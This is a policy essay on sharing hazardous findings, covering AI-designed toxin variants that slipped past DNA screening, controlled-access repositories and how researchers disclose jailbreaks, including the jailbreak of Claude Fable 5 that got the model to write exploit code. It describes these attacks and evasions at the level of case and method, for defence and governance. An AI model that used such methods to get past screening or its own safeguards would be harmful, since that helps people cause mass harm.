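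In 2024, Kevin Esvelt was a co-author of a 299-page report that was not yet public. It warned that mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, could be catastrophic. Before the report came out, he ran the experiment described in Esvelt (2025), *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror bacterium. Ten could use the chatbot Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the web, and two had only the web.

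The biologists did not learn of the danger from the chatbot, Sonnet. Those who used it averaged 28.5 out of 100, while the two without it averaged 43.5. An old magazine article on the subject scored 36. When Esvelt questioned the same model, trying not to give anything away, its summary scored 80. A smaller model, Haiku 3.5, scored 5 even with his guidance. The biologists had mostly accepted Sonnet's mistaken first answers, whereas Esvelt kept asking it to reconsider.

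A redacted warning usually gives the conclusion and removes the reasoning. A reader who knows the conclusion has part of Esvelt's advantage, because they can tell when the chatbot is going wrong and push it to try again. The experiment didn't test this directly, since Esvelt knew the reasoning too. But it suggests that AI makes it riskier to warn that a particular thing would be disastrous, without explaining why, than to say nothing specific.

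Esvelt is right to call his experiment a case study. It covered only one threat, its control group had only two people, Sonnet itself graded the answers, and Esvelt admits that he may have given hints unintentionally. The models date from 2024, and he expected later ones might reveal such dangers to experts who didn't know what to look for, and eventually to people without any training. He proposes training "spotter" models, each of which recognises one secret threat, and having them check test conversations with new AI systems. If a system started to describe the threat, its developer could add safeguards before releasing it.

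Papers that nobody thought of redacting pose a different danger. Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, chose 51 papers in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language. They got past the safeguards of three leading models of 2025 and had each model plan a harmful use for the data or tools in each paper. All three models produced plans that looked plausible in all five research areas covered, including work meant to make AI fairer.

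Looking plausible is a low standard. Nobody carried out the plans, and the models only simulated the results. The models also graded the plans, and their scores differed widely, with GPT-4.1 giving the highest and Gemini 2.5 Pro much lower ones. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that people need to do the grading. They also chose papers for their potential for misuse, so the results don't apply to the average paper. Because the papers were complete, the study doesn't show that AI can restore what an author has removed. It does suggest that an author who removes only what looks dangerous will miss some of the harmful uses.

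The clearest evidence on whether removal works comes from a study of datasets. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) tested deleting the sensitive entries from a chemical dataset before sharing it. They used a harmless property, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, and treated the molecules with the highest values as secret. A model trained on the remaining data could still predict the missing values. When the secret part was a tenth or half of the dataset, deleting it did not make the predictions for those molecules less accurate, because the model had learned the pattern from the rest.

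Campbell and colleagues got better results by keeping the sensitive entries but replacing their molecules with similar ones. When a tenth of the data was sensitive, the strongest version of this swap made the model useless for that tenth and reduced its accuracy on everything else by 12%. When nine tenths was sensitive, the damage to the rest was severe, and anyone who had a little of the true data could quickly undo the protection.

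The drawback is that the shared data are partly wrong. Someone designing a medicine may need to know exactly which molecules are toxic, and a patient could be hurt if scrambled data make a toxic molecule look safe. Researchers who publish such data should say prominently that the data are scrambled. Otherwise they are making one of the convenient exceptions to truthfulness that Bostrom warned about.

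### How the missing part gets out

Removed details can also become public without AI. A paragraph that an author deletes may survive in an earlier draft, a grant application or a recorded talk. If a tester blacks out the brand of the lockers but cites the Pellbox repair manual in a footnote, readers can learn the brand from the footnote. Fouchier had described his experiment at a conference months before the board asked him to omit anything. Urbina and his co-authors lost control of the timing rather than the details, because the journal published their paper early by mistake. They learned of it from blogs.

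Lewis and colleagues point out that trying to hide information late can be worse than never trying, because the argument over whether to publish becomes news and attackers learn from it which approach the experts fear. They therefore want researchers to decide what they will publish before starting work that is likely to produce something hazardous.

Pieces of information that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose that a newspaper names Pellbox but not the trick, while a courier company warns its drivers that "one brand of locker" accepts expired codes. Each has left something out, but a thief who reads both has the whole method. The newspaper and the courier company would have done better to coordinate what they left out. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a piece of information is more dangerous when few other pieces are missing, and that the most dangerous piece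 is the one that would be hardest to find independently. That piece may be a dull laboratory technique, so an editor who removes the sentence that sounds frightening may have removed the wrong thing.

Finally, a visible gap makes people curious. After the paper on toxic molecules came out, people emailed the company to ask for the molecules. The company refused and hasn't said who asked. Most were probably just interested. But a black bar in a transcript shows everyone where the interesting part is and roughly how long it is. An author can avoid this by rewriting the passage so that no gap shows, but readers who don't know something is missing will judge the evidence as if it were complete, and may dismiss a sound warning as vague. A reasonable compromise is to state once, at the beginning, that some details have been removed and why, and then rewrite the text without marking where.

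## How do controlled-access repositories share what was withheld?

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals refused every emailed request for its toxic molecules, presumably including some from toxicologists with good reasons. A controlled-access repository is meant to serve such researchers. The journals in the bird flu dispute had wanted one but couldn't find one.

In the best-known example from AI research, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could disguise hazardous proteins from the software meant to detect them.

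### The Paraphrase Project

A scientist who wants to test a new protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. The company's software first compares the order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI could change a toxin's sequence so much that the software no longer recognised it, but keep the shape that largely determines what a protein does. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

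Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at Microsoft, used freely available AI tools to design thousands of variants of the poison ricin, working only on a computer. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the designs through their screening software, which failed to detect them. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* reports that four companies took part in this first test. One of them used software from RTX BBN Technologies, where the engineer Jacob Beal watched 10,000 variants go through "like a hot knife through butter".

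Horvitz had wanted a case study for an October 2023 workshop on AI safety. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this." Horvitz and Wittmann showed it to a few trusted people instead. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz said that a White House biosecurity official called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't know about and so have had no days to fix.

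The researchers then worked confidentially with the makers of screening software for ten months. Wittmann recalled that the first repair took a week or two. To test whether the repair worked for anything besides ricin, they expanded the test to 62 toxins that governments control and 10 viral proteins, and produced about 70,000 variants. Around July 2024, they disclosed the flaw and the repair together to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of more than 40 DNA companies and other organisations.

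Before the repairs, some programs caught many of the dangerous-looking variants and others caught hardly any. Afterwards, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original protein, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. Because this is an average across programs, one of them may have missed considerably more than 3%.

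Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed ones would be poisonous. Natalio Krasnogor, a synthetic biologist at Newcastle University, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that the risk was serious, but that turning a design into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Some of the designs may be impossible to make.

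Repairing the software took much less time than deciding what to publish. According to Wittmann, the first paper took a month and the expansion two, and the group then spent at least a year and a half deciding what to include. Some advisers told them never to share such information, while others said that nobcould build defences without it. Horvitz had been trying to stop the wrong people from reproducing the study, so he wasn't surprised when the journal Science rejected their first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce it.

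Science published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) on 2 October 2025, after the researchers had arranged for a non-profit organisation to look after the sensitive parts. Co-author Tessa Alexanian says the published paper contains a lot of information that the preprint left out. The researchers had asked whether making the data public would change the risk at all, which she says allowed them to publish more.

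### What an applicant has to do

The non-profit is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), where Alexanian is a technical lead. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the four-step procedure.

1. The applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
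3. An approved applicant signs an agreement on how they will use the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it.
4. IBBIS releases the material, which it has sorted into tiers according to how dangerous it is.

Alexanian described three sensitive tiers on the podcast. The first holds the rewritten protein sequences. Someone with the right skills could produce similar ones using public tools, so the list mostly saves them work. The second adds whether the screening software flagged each sequence, which is more useful to an attacker. The third is the complete software the researchers used, which would help someone who couldn't have assembled it. Controlled access therefore mostly protects against people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who can use a method but not invent it. Beal similarly told Microsoft that restricting access doesn't stop people who already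 have the skills.

The committee is supposed to look for reasons to reject applicants rather than make them prove they deserve access. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and lets them dispute the reasons. Alexanian said this procedure draws heavily on how DNA companies already check their customers.

The arrangement also covers what happens in later years. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes, and an endowment from Microsoft is meant to pay for the work permanently. Without such provisions, a withheld file tends to end up on the computer of a researcher who has changed jobs. Declassification may come fairly soon, because there is little point in guarding the products of old tools once attackers have better ones. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience pointed out in 2025 that the AI tools in the study were already two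 years old, and he wanted someone to repeat the work every six months.

A year after the launch, there seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has approved or how long they waited. Without them, it's hard to tell whether the system is running smoothly or hardly anyone is using it. IBBIS could publish these numbers without helping an attacker, and they would be the first real evidence on whether the method works. Alexanian called the system a pilot and asked people who try to get access and fail to say why.

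### Other gates

Medical researchers have used similar committees for years, mainly to protect patients. DNA can identify the person it came from even without a name attached, so the American genomic platform described in BioData Catalyst's *About data access* puts some of its data in an open tier and the rest in a controlled one. FaceBase, which stores data on how faces develop, explains that researchers applying to a data access committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) must specify the data they want, describe their planned research and name any collaborators. FITBIR's *Informatics System Data Access Request* (2026) describes the same kind of committee reviewing requests for data on brain injuries.

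IBBIS asks for much the same information, but its committee has a harder job because the main danger with disguised toxins is a researcher who lies about their purpose, and a liar can fill in the form as well as an honest applicant. With patient data, the main danger is carelessness, which a committee can partly assess by asking how the researcher will store the files.

A quicker option is a gated dataset on a model hub, a website where people share AI models and data. The uploader can require visitors to give their contact details, then approve them individually or automatically. This costs almost nothing, but how carefully visitors are checked depends on the uploader, who may have no security training and may lose interest.

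Some test questions are shared only with AI developers. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 biology questions, written by 15 specialists, for developers to try on a model before they release it. The model should refuse to answer 398 of these for ordinary users and answer the other 144, which test whether it refuses too much. Of the 398, 149 could reasonably be answered for a verified researcher. The public can't see the full set, but a public tracker reports how often leading models refuse. A tracker that names the models also reveals which of them refuse least. Bakerlee and Alexanian warned against publishing that kind of list for DNA companies, although a list of chatbots does give the developers of the lowest-ranked ones a reason to improve.

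The most ambitious design would restrict data before anyone trains an AI model on it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five "biosecurity data levels". Level 0 has no restrictions and covers the vast majority of biological data. Level 1 covers general information about viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers traits of viruses that might cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they can infect. Level 3 covers how viruses likely to infect people spread and cause disease. Level 4 covers variants that are more contagious, more harmful or better at evading immunity than natural viruses, which would presumably include Fouchier's flu. The restrictions would apply only to new data.

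Some evidence supports the proposal. When the developers of two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of the training, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some of the people behind the proposal then trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting other such viruses. Leaving the data out makes a model less capable, but anyone with both the model and the data can restore the capability, so Bloomfield and colleagues want to control access to the data as well.

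They assume that models need data from experiments showing what a virus does, as well as its genetic sequence, to gain the most dangerous abilities. They admit that several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this proves generally possible. The chemical experiment by Campbell and colleagues, in which a model predicted values that the researchers had deleted, is another reason to doubt the assumption.

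| Design | Who decides | What an approved person gets | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBBIS | A committee of biosecurity experts | Files, sorted by hazard | The public |
| NIH committees | A committee for each collection of data | Files about patients | The patients |
| Gated dataset on a model hub | The uploader | Files | Depends on the dataset |
| BioTIER | The researchers who wrote the questions | Test questions, if the person works for an AI developer | The public |
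| Biosecurity data levels (a proposal) | Governments, funders and other organisations | Files at the lower levels, supervised use at the highest | The public |

### Using data without a copy

For the most sensitive levels, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend "trusted research environments". A researcher sends a program to the computer that holds the data, the program runs there, and staff check the results before releasing them. Researchers already use health records this way through OpenSAFELY in England. SOMAR, an archive of social media data, similarly lets researchers use its restricted datasets only inside a secure environment.

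Suppose a repository holds 500 messages that persuade the chatbot Tansy to help with a locker theft, and a researcher has written a new filter to stop them. She sends the filter to the repository. The staff run it on all 500 messages and tell her that it stopped 460, so she learns how well it works without seeing any of them.

But she could also send a filter that stops only messages containing the word "courier", and she would learn from the result how many do. With enough filters like that, she could work out much of the messages' content. The staff therefore have to check what researchers send in as well as what they take out, and limit how often each researcher can submit a query.

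This method measures a defence well but gives little help in repairing it, because the researcher most needs to read the 40 messages that got through. A company whose DNA screening misses 3% of the variants has the same problem. A sensible compromise would be to let most researchers run tests on the spot and to release the missed examples only to people who maintain a defence.

An AI model may memorise its training data, so Bloomfield and colleagues would stop researchers from taking away the parameters of a model trained on highly hazardous data. They add that existing environments have not handled large AI training runs, which may need special computers.

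### Who counts as legitimate?

A committee can verify a person's name and employer, but these are weak evidence of intent. Anthropic couldn't tell what the scientists it banned in 2026 intended, even though it had their conversations, and IBBIS has only a form and perhaps a few references.

*Know your scientist* proposes leaving much of the checking to employers. Researchers who want to use a biological AI tool would apply through their own institution, which would confirm their identity and vouch for the work, and the tool's host would keep a list of institutions it trusts. A university knows its staff much better than a distant committee does. However, a small company without a safety committee may have to find an established institution to sponsor it, and a list drawn up in a rich country could easily omit a good university in a poor one. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access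 Program*, which offers a less restricted version of its AI services, is likewise open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

IBBIS is more flexible and accepts a good explanation from people with no affiliation. This is fairer, and it also helps with checking claims, because useful critics, such as the pseudonymous 1a3orn, don't always have an affiliation. A repository that admits only people from well-known institutions will mostly admit people who know one another and may share the same mistakes.

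Repositories could spare most applicants strict checks by reserving them for more dangerous material. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) applies this approach to AI tools. According to a summary in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), it sorts the tools into four levels of risk, with no checks on users at the lowest level, and project documents and institutional oversight required at the highest.

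FABBS (2026), a federation of American societies for psychology and brain science, complained that NIH's draft rules on controlled access treat all types of data alike, whatever the risk to privacy, because NIH based them on rules against threats to national security. Few NIH-funded datasets are nearly that dangerous. FABBS asked NIH to adopt tiered rules instead.

### What can go wrong after approval

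A signed promise doesn't stop a recipient from copying a file, and the risk of a leak grows with each recipient. If each independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. A repository that gives many people access is therefore likely to lose control of its files eventually, so it should share only material whose leak would do tolerable harm.

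GISAID, a database through which laboratories share virus sequences on condition that users follow its rules, describes a dispute with a website developer in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026). It had supplied the developer with data for a website that was supposed to show only summaries. According to GISAID, visitors could download details of more than 17 million viruses, and the developer also published a tool that let people fetch the data anonymously, after repeatedly promising not to. GISAID cut off the supply. It also accuses the developer of misrepresenting their dealings, so the developer presumably gives a different account. GISAID's rules protect the laboratories that contribute data, and the case didn't involve a weapon. But cutting off the supply couldn't retrieve data that people had already downloaded, and the same would apply to data about toxins.

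Bloomfield and colleagues list ways to catch a leak. A repository can hide a different mark in each recipient's copy, log who opened what, watch for unusually large downloads, or add fake entries that raise an alarm when someone uses them. None of these is foolproof. Editing can destroy the marks, and someone might frame another person by planting that person's mark. A fake entry could end up in honest research, much like the scrambled molecules in the chemical dataset.

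A leak from IBBIS would probably do less damage than readers might expect from the secrecy, because the AI tools are public and the companies have repaired their software. The exception is the record of which variants the repaired software still missed.

### Who pays, and who can check the result?

Somebody has to review applications, store the files securely and answer complaints for as long as the material is dangerous. Microsoft could afford an endowment to cover this for a single paper, but most university laboratories can't. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, adds that these committees took years to start giving credit for free software and would give little for a controlled-access release. A young biologist who restricts access to her work would therefore take on years of extra work and might harm her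 career.

Sharing one repository among many projects would reduce the cost, and Alexanian said IBBIS was already talking to others with hazardous findings about AI and biology. Journals and funders could also treat a controlled release as equal to an open one, at no cost to themselves.

Review also takes time, which matters most in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers this problem for the biosecurity data levels. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But somebody has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and the data are most valuable in the first days, when nobody is sure. It would be safer to lift the restrictions automatically as soon as health officials report an unusual cluster of cases, and to restore them if the report turns out to be a false alarm.

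Controlled access is clearly better for checking results than withholding the details from everyone. The false alarm about botulinum toxin ended when other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, which could have been sent under an agreement like the one IBBIS uses. The editors at Science evidently agreed, since they accepted a paper that shared its details through controlled access after rejecting one that left details out.

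Two things could still hinder independent checks. An approved researcher who can't reproduce the result needs to be free to say so publicly, so the promise of secrecy should cover only the hazardous files, not the researcher's conclusions. IBBIS is also not entirely independent of the paper whose files it controls, because Microsoft's endowment pays for the work and Alexanian is one of the paper's authors. There is no sign that IBBIS would turn away a critic, and its practice of giving reasons makes it harder to do so quietly. Still, it would be better if people with no connection to a paper decided who may check it.

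### Why jailbreaks are different

AI safety findings, including jailbreaks, don't seem to have a controlled-access repository with an outside committee, published rules and permanent funding. Researchers have proposed a clearinghouse for jailbreaks, and AI companies share some findings with one another, but an outsider who wants to study a dangerous jailbreak has no obvious place to apply.

The IBBIS system would need changes to work for jailbreaks. A jailbreak for a hosted chatbot may stop working within days, so by the time a committee approves a request, the material may be mainly of historical interest. It could then be published, unless a variation still works. A jailbreak for an open-weight model stays useful as long as people keep copies of the model, so the repository might never be able to declassify it. The committee would need to understand fraud and hacking as well as biology,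 because a universal jailbreak helps with all three. Many of the people who are best at finding jailbreaks are hobbyists with no institution to vouch for them, so a strict repository could refuse access to the people who supplied its contents.

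## What should someone who finds a jailbreak disclose, to whom and when?

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to tell somebody who can stop it from working before anyone else can study it. After decades of argument over how to report ordinary software flaws, most software companies and independent researchers settled on coordinated disclosure. Much of that practice suits jailbreaks, but it works partly because researchers can threaten to publish everything if a company does nothing, and nobody responsible would publish a working jailbreak that helps people make weapons.

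### How software security does it

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the company that makes the program. The company acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and writes a fix, while both sides keep quiet. When the fix is ready, or an embargo (usually 45 to 90 days) runs out, they publish an advisory that tells users what was wrong and what to install.

If several companies' products have the same flaw, a coordinator can tell them all and arrange a shared publication date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this since 1988. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave call coordinated disclosure a hard-won compromise under which no company can suppress a finding forever, and they want the same for AI. Barton-Cooper finds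 jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, so they know the problem well and would also benefit from better disclosure terms.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, doesn't let the company with the flaw decide when the embargo ends. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had let companies decide for over a decade before the team existed, and many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team gives companies 90 days to release a fix. If a company releases one in that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. A company that is nearly finished can get 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

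Since February 2015, companies have fixed about 85% of the 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 12% within the extra fortnight. Google Project Zero published the other 60 before users had a fix. The contrast with the earlier decade is large, though there is no comparison group and companies may have become faster for reasons other than the deadline. The team had made only ten exceptions in about 2,100 cases. It waited 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors that were unusually hard to fix.

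### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of telling the public about flaws much earlier. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the company and the product and give the date of the report and the deadline, but would publish no technical details until later. This is roughly the third rung on the ladder of detail.

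The main aim was to reach companies that use other companies' software in their own products. If a chip maker fixes a flaw in its software, for example, a phone's owner is safe only after the phone maker adds the fix and the owner installs it. With early notice, the phone maker knows to start asking the chip maker about the flaw.

Willis's argument that the notices won't help attackers, because everybody knows complex software has flaws, is convincing for a single notice but less so for the whole list. On Google Project Zero's public list (2026), as updated on 3 November 2026, 30 of the 44 open reports concerned one company's image-handling software. An attacker can learn from this where some very good researchers have recently found many flaws.

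Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on companies, but worried about needless panic and pointed out that Google gains when customers lose confidence in its competitors. The list is somewhat reassuring on the last point, because five of the six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

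### Why a jailbreak is harder to disclose

Project Zero thinks it can publish an unfixed flaw without helping attackers much, because a typical report describes only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine. Someone who could do the rest of the work could probably have found another way in. A jailbreak can be much closer to a finished tool, which people with no special skill can copy and use right away.

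If a company decides that a reported flaw isn't a security problem, Google Project Zero publishes the details with the label "WontFix". This is a clever rule because it discourages companies from dismissing real flaws. It also does little damage in software, where Project Zero and the companies rarely disagree about how serious a flaw is. AI companies and testers disagree much more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even FAR.AI finds that developers listen to its reports but contest the severity, choose their own timetable and don't promise to act. A tester who responded by publishing the jailbreak would put the public at risk because of the company's mistake.

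The tester can still make the weaker threat of announcing that a company has known about a jailbreak for a month and hasn't fixed it. The announcement would embarrass the company without revealing the method, although it may also encourage people to look for it.

Jailbreaks also spread across companies more easily than most software flaws, and some universal jailbreaks work on several companies' models. Two researchers, Fire and Rokach, reported one such jailbreak to the developers of several leading models. According to Futurism, some companies never replied and others said that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

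A tester should also check variations of a jailbreak before agreeing that the company has fixed it, since a new filter may miss some of them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, explains that a model learns from examples where to draw the line between requests to answer and requests to refuse. No model draws that line perfectly, so some harmful requests will always get through. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic, and say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both can be true, since blocking one class of jailbreaks doesn't block the next.

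The tester may also be breaking the rules, because companies usually forbid users to seek harmful material from their chatbots, and testers have to do that. In software, many companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) includes one, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of models. In the same section, Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks, so a tester can't be sure whether the promise applies to them.

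A disclosure deadline makes little sense for an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix the copies people already have. It is still worth telling the companies that run the model for customers, and the developer, who can improve the next version.

### Where a tester could report in 2026

Bounties pay the most for reporting a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. An earlier Anthropic programme offered up to $15,000. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. This partly addresses Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that bounties are open for only a month or two at a time.

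Both companies choose who may take part and require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need the company's consent to reveal jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applied its NDA to all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. Participants see a set of questions about how to make biological weapons, and those shouldn't be on the internet. A tester who published a jailbreak before the company had fixed it could also do real harm. But neither concern is a reason to stop a tester from saying, a year after the fix, that a particular model once had a universal jailbreak and that the company took five weeks to fix it. That information would help customers and officials and be nearly useless to an attacker. The arrangement is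 also rather one-sided, since Anthropic may publish whatever participants send in.

The NDAs also cause a problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may warn the other companies. In its policy on ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic asks people to report a shared flaw separately to every company affected and promises never to restrict such reports. There is no obvious reason to give someone who reports a login page flaw better terms than someone who reports a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons.

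Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that someone who is outside the bounties, or won't sign an NDA, has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological or other weapons. This is too strong in the case of Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form that anyone can use to report universal biology jailbreaks. The rules of its security bounty exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. Still, the form isn't a full disclosure process, because Anthropic doesn't say there whether the sender will get a reply, when it will fix the problem or what the sender may publish.

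OpenAI also runs a public bounty for safety flaws. The company excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts that are easy to find with a search engine, but may consider, case by case, flaws that lead directly to harm. This is a reasonable way to avoid thousands of trivial reports.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the other large American developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), explicitly exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. SpaceXAI gives an email address instead. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

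| Route | Who can use it | Highest reward | May the finder publish after the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with consent |
| Anthropic, biology form | Anyone | None stated | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing on the timing |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Only with consent |
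| Google, buttons in the product | Any user | None stated | Unclear |
| SpaceXAI, email | Anyone | None stated | Unclear |

Google says a disclosure programme isn't the right solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting buttons in its products. Its argument has some merit, because if models will always have jailbreaks, paying for them one at a time could cost a lot without fixing the underlying weakness.

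But parts of a problem can be urgent even if solving all of it takes years. Google told The New York Times that its newest models would no longer answer the worst of the questions scientists had asked, so it can evidently fix particular failures. The buttons are also a poor substitute. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but they could not explain how the jailbreak worked and had no assurance that anyone would act.

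Companies may also have a less respectable reason for not answering, which is fear of lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this fear can deter developers from documenting risks, because the documents could later help to prove negligence. This would explain some of the silence, but so would a small team receiving more messages than it can answer.

A tester who dislikes the terms can also post the jailbreak on social media, and many do. Some could sell it, and Anthropic has cited that danger as a reason to have well-paid legitimate channels. Strict NDAs may therefore make some jailbreaks more public.

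### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a report of a jailbreak led to one of the most popular AI products in the world going offline.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but had much stronger safeguards against being used this way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

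The US government learned of this and, on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone. CNAS says that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that no government had previously used export controls this way against an AI model. The controls ended on 30 June, as DW reported, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune.

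Anthropic and government officials disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. CNAS reports that Anthropic at first called it potentially narrow and said the government had offered only "verbal evidence", while officials stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic said that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers could get everything the jailbreak provided from other models.

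That is the right comparison, but it came from a company that badly wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic adds that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. A statement from CAISI would have been more persuasive. The government's decision to lift the controls fits Anthropic's account, but Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards by then, so the decision doesn't show who was right about the original ones.

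Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks innocent requests from programmers more often. If companies respond to every minor jailbreak this way, their products will get steadily more annoying without getting much safer.

Reporting a jailbreak to officials can have large consequences even if the public never sees the method. Anyone who reports one should also try the same task on older models and ordinary tools, and include the results. This takes an afternoon, and a sensible official will want to know the results first.

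When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit one without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing for submissions. They think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because the government pressured it, not because the risk is lower.

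The pressure probably explains the timing. But biology also warrants more care, because a dangerous fact about a virus stays dangerous after the jailbreak is fixed. This justifies withholding the chatbot's answers, and perhaps the prompts, for much longer, but not hiding the existence of a jailbreak that the company has fixed.

### Grading a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began to draft a common scale for cyber jailbreaks. The Anthropic draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on four things:

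- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools (capability gain, another name for uplift)
- how many kinds of attack it helps with (breadth)
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack (ease of weaponization)
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the method (discoverability)

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the grading stops. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner finds Log4Shell. Going by Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would presumably score close to zero too.

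The last of the four measures, discoverability, causes a problem for disclosure. A method that a trusted person keeps confidential scores zero, and one that is already public scores the maximum. This accurately describes the current danger, but if a company uses the score to decide what to fix first, a tester who reports a method discreetly may wait longer for a fix than one who posts it online.

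It also assumes that nobody else will find the method. Attackers are certainly looking for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Skilled testers can find one quickly. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

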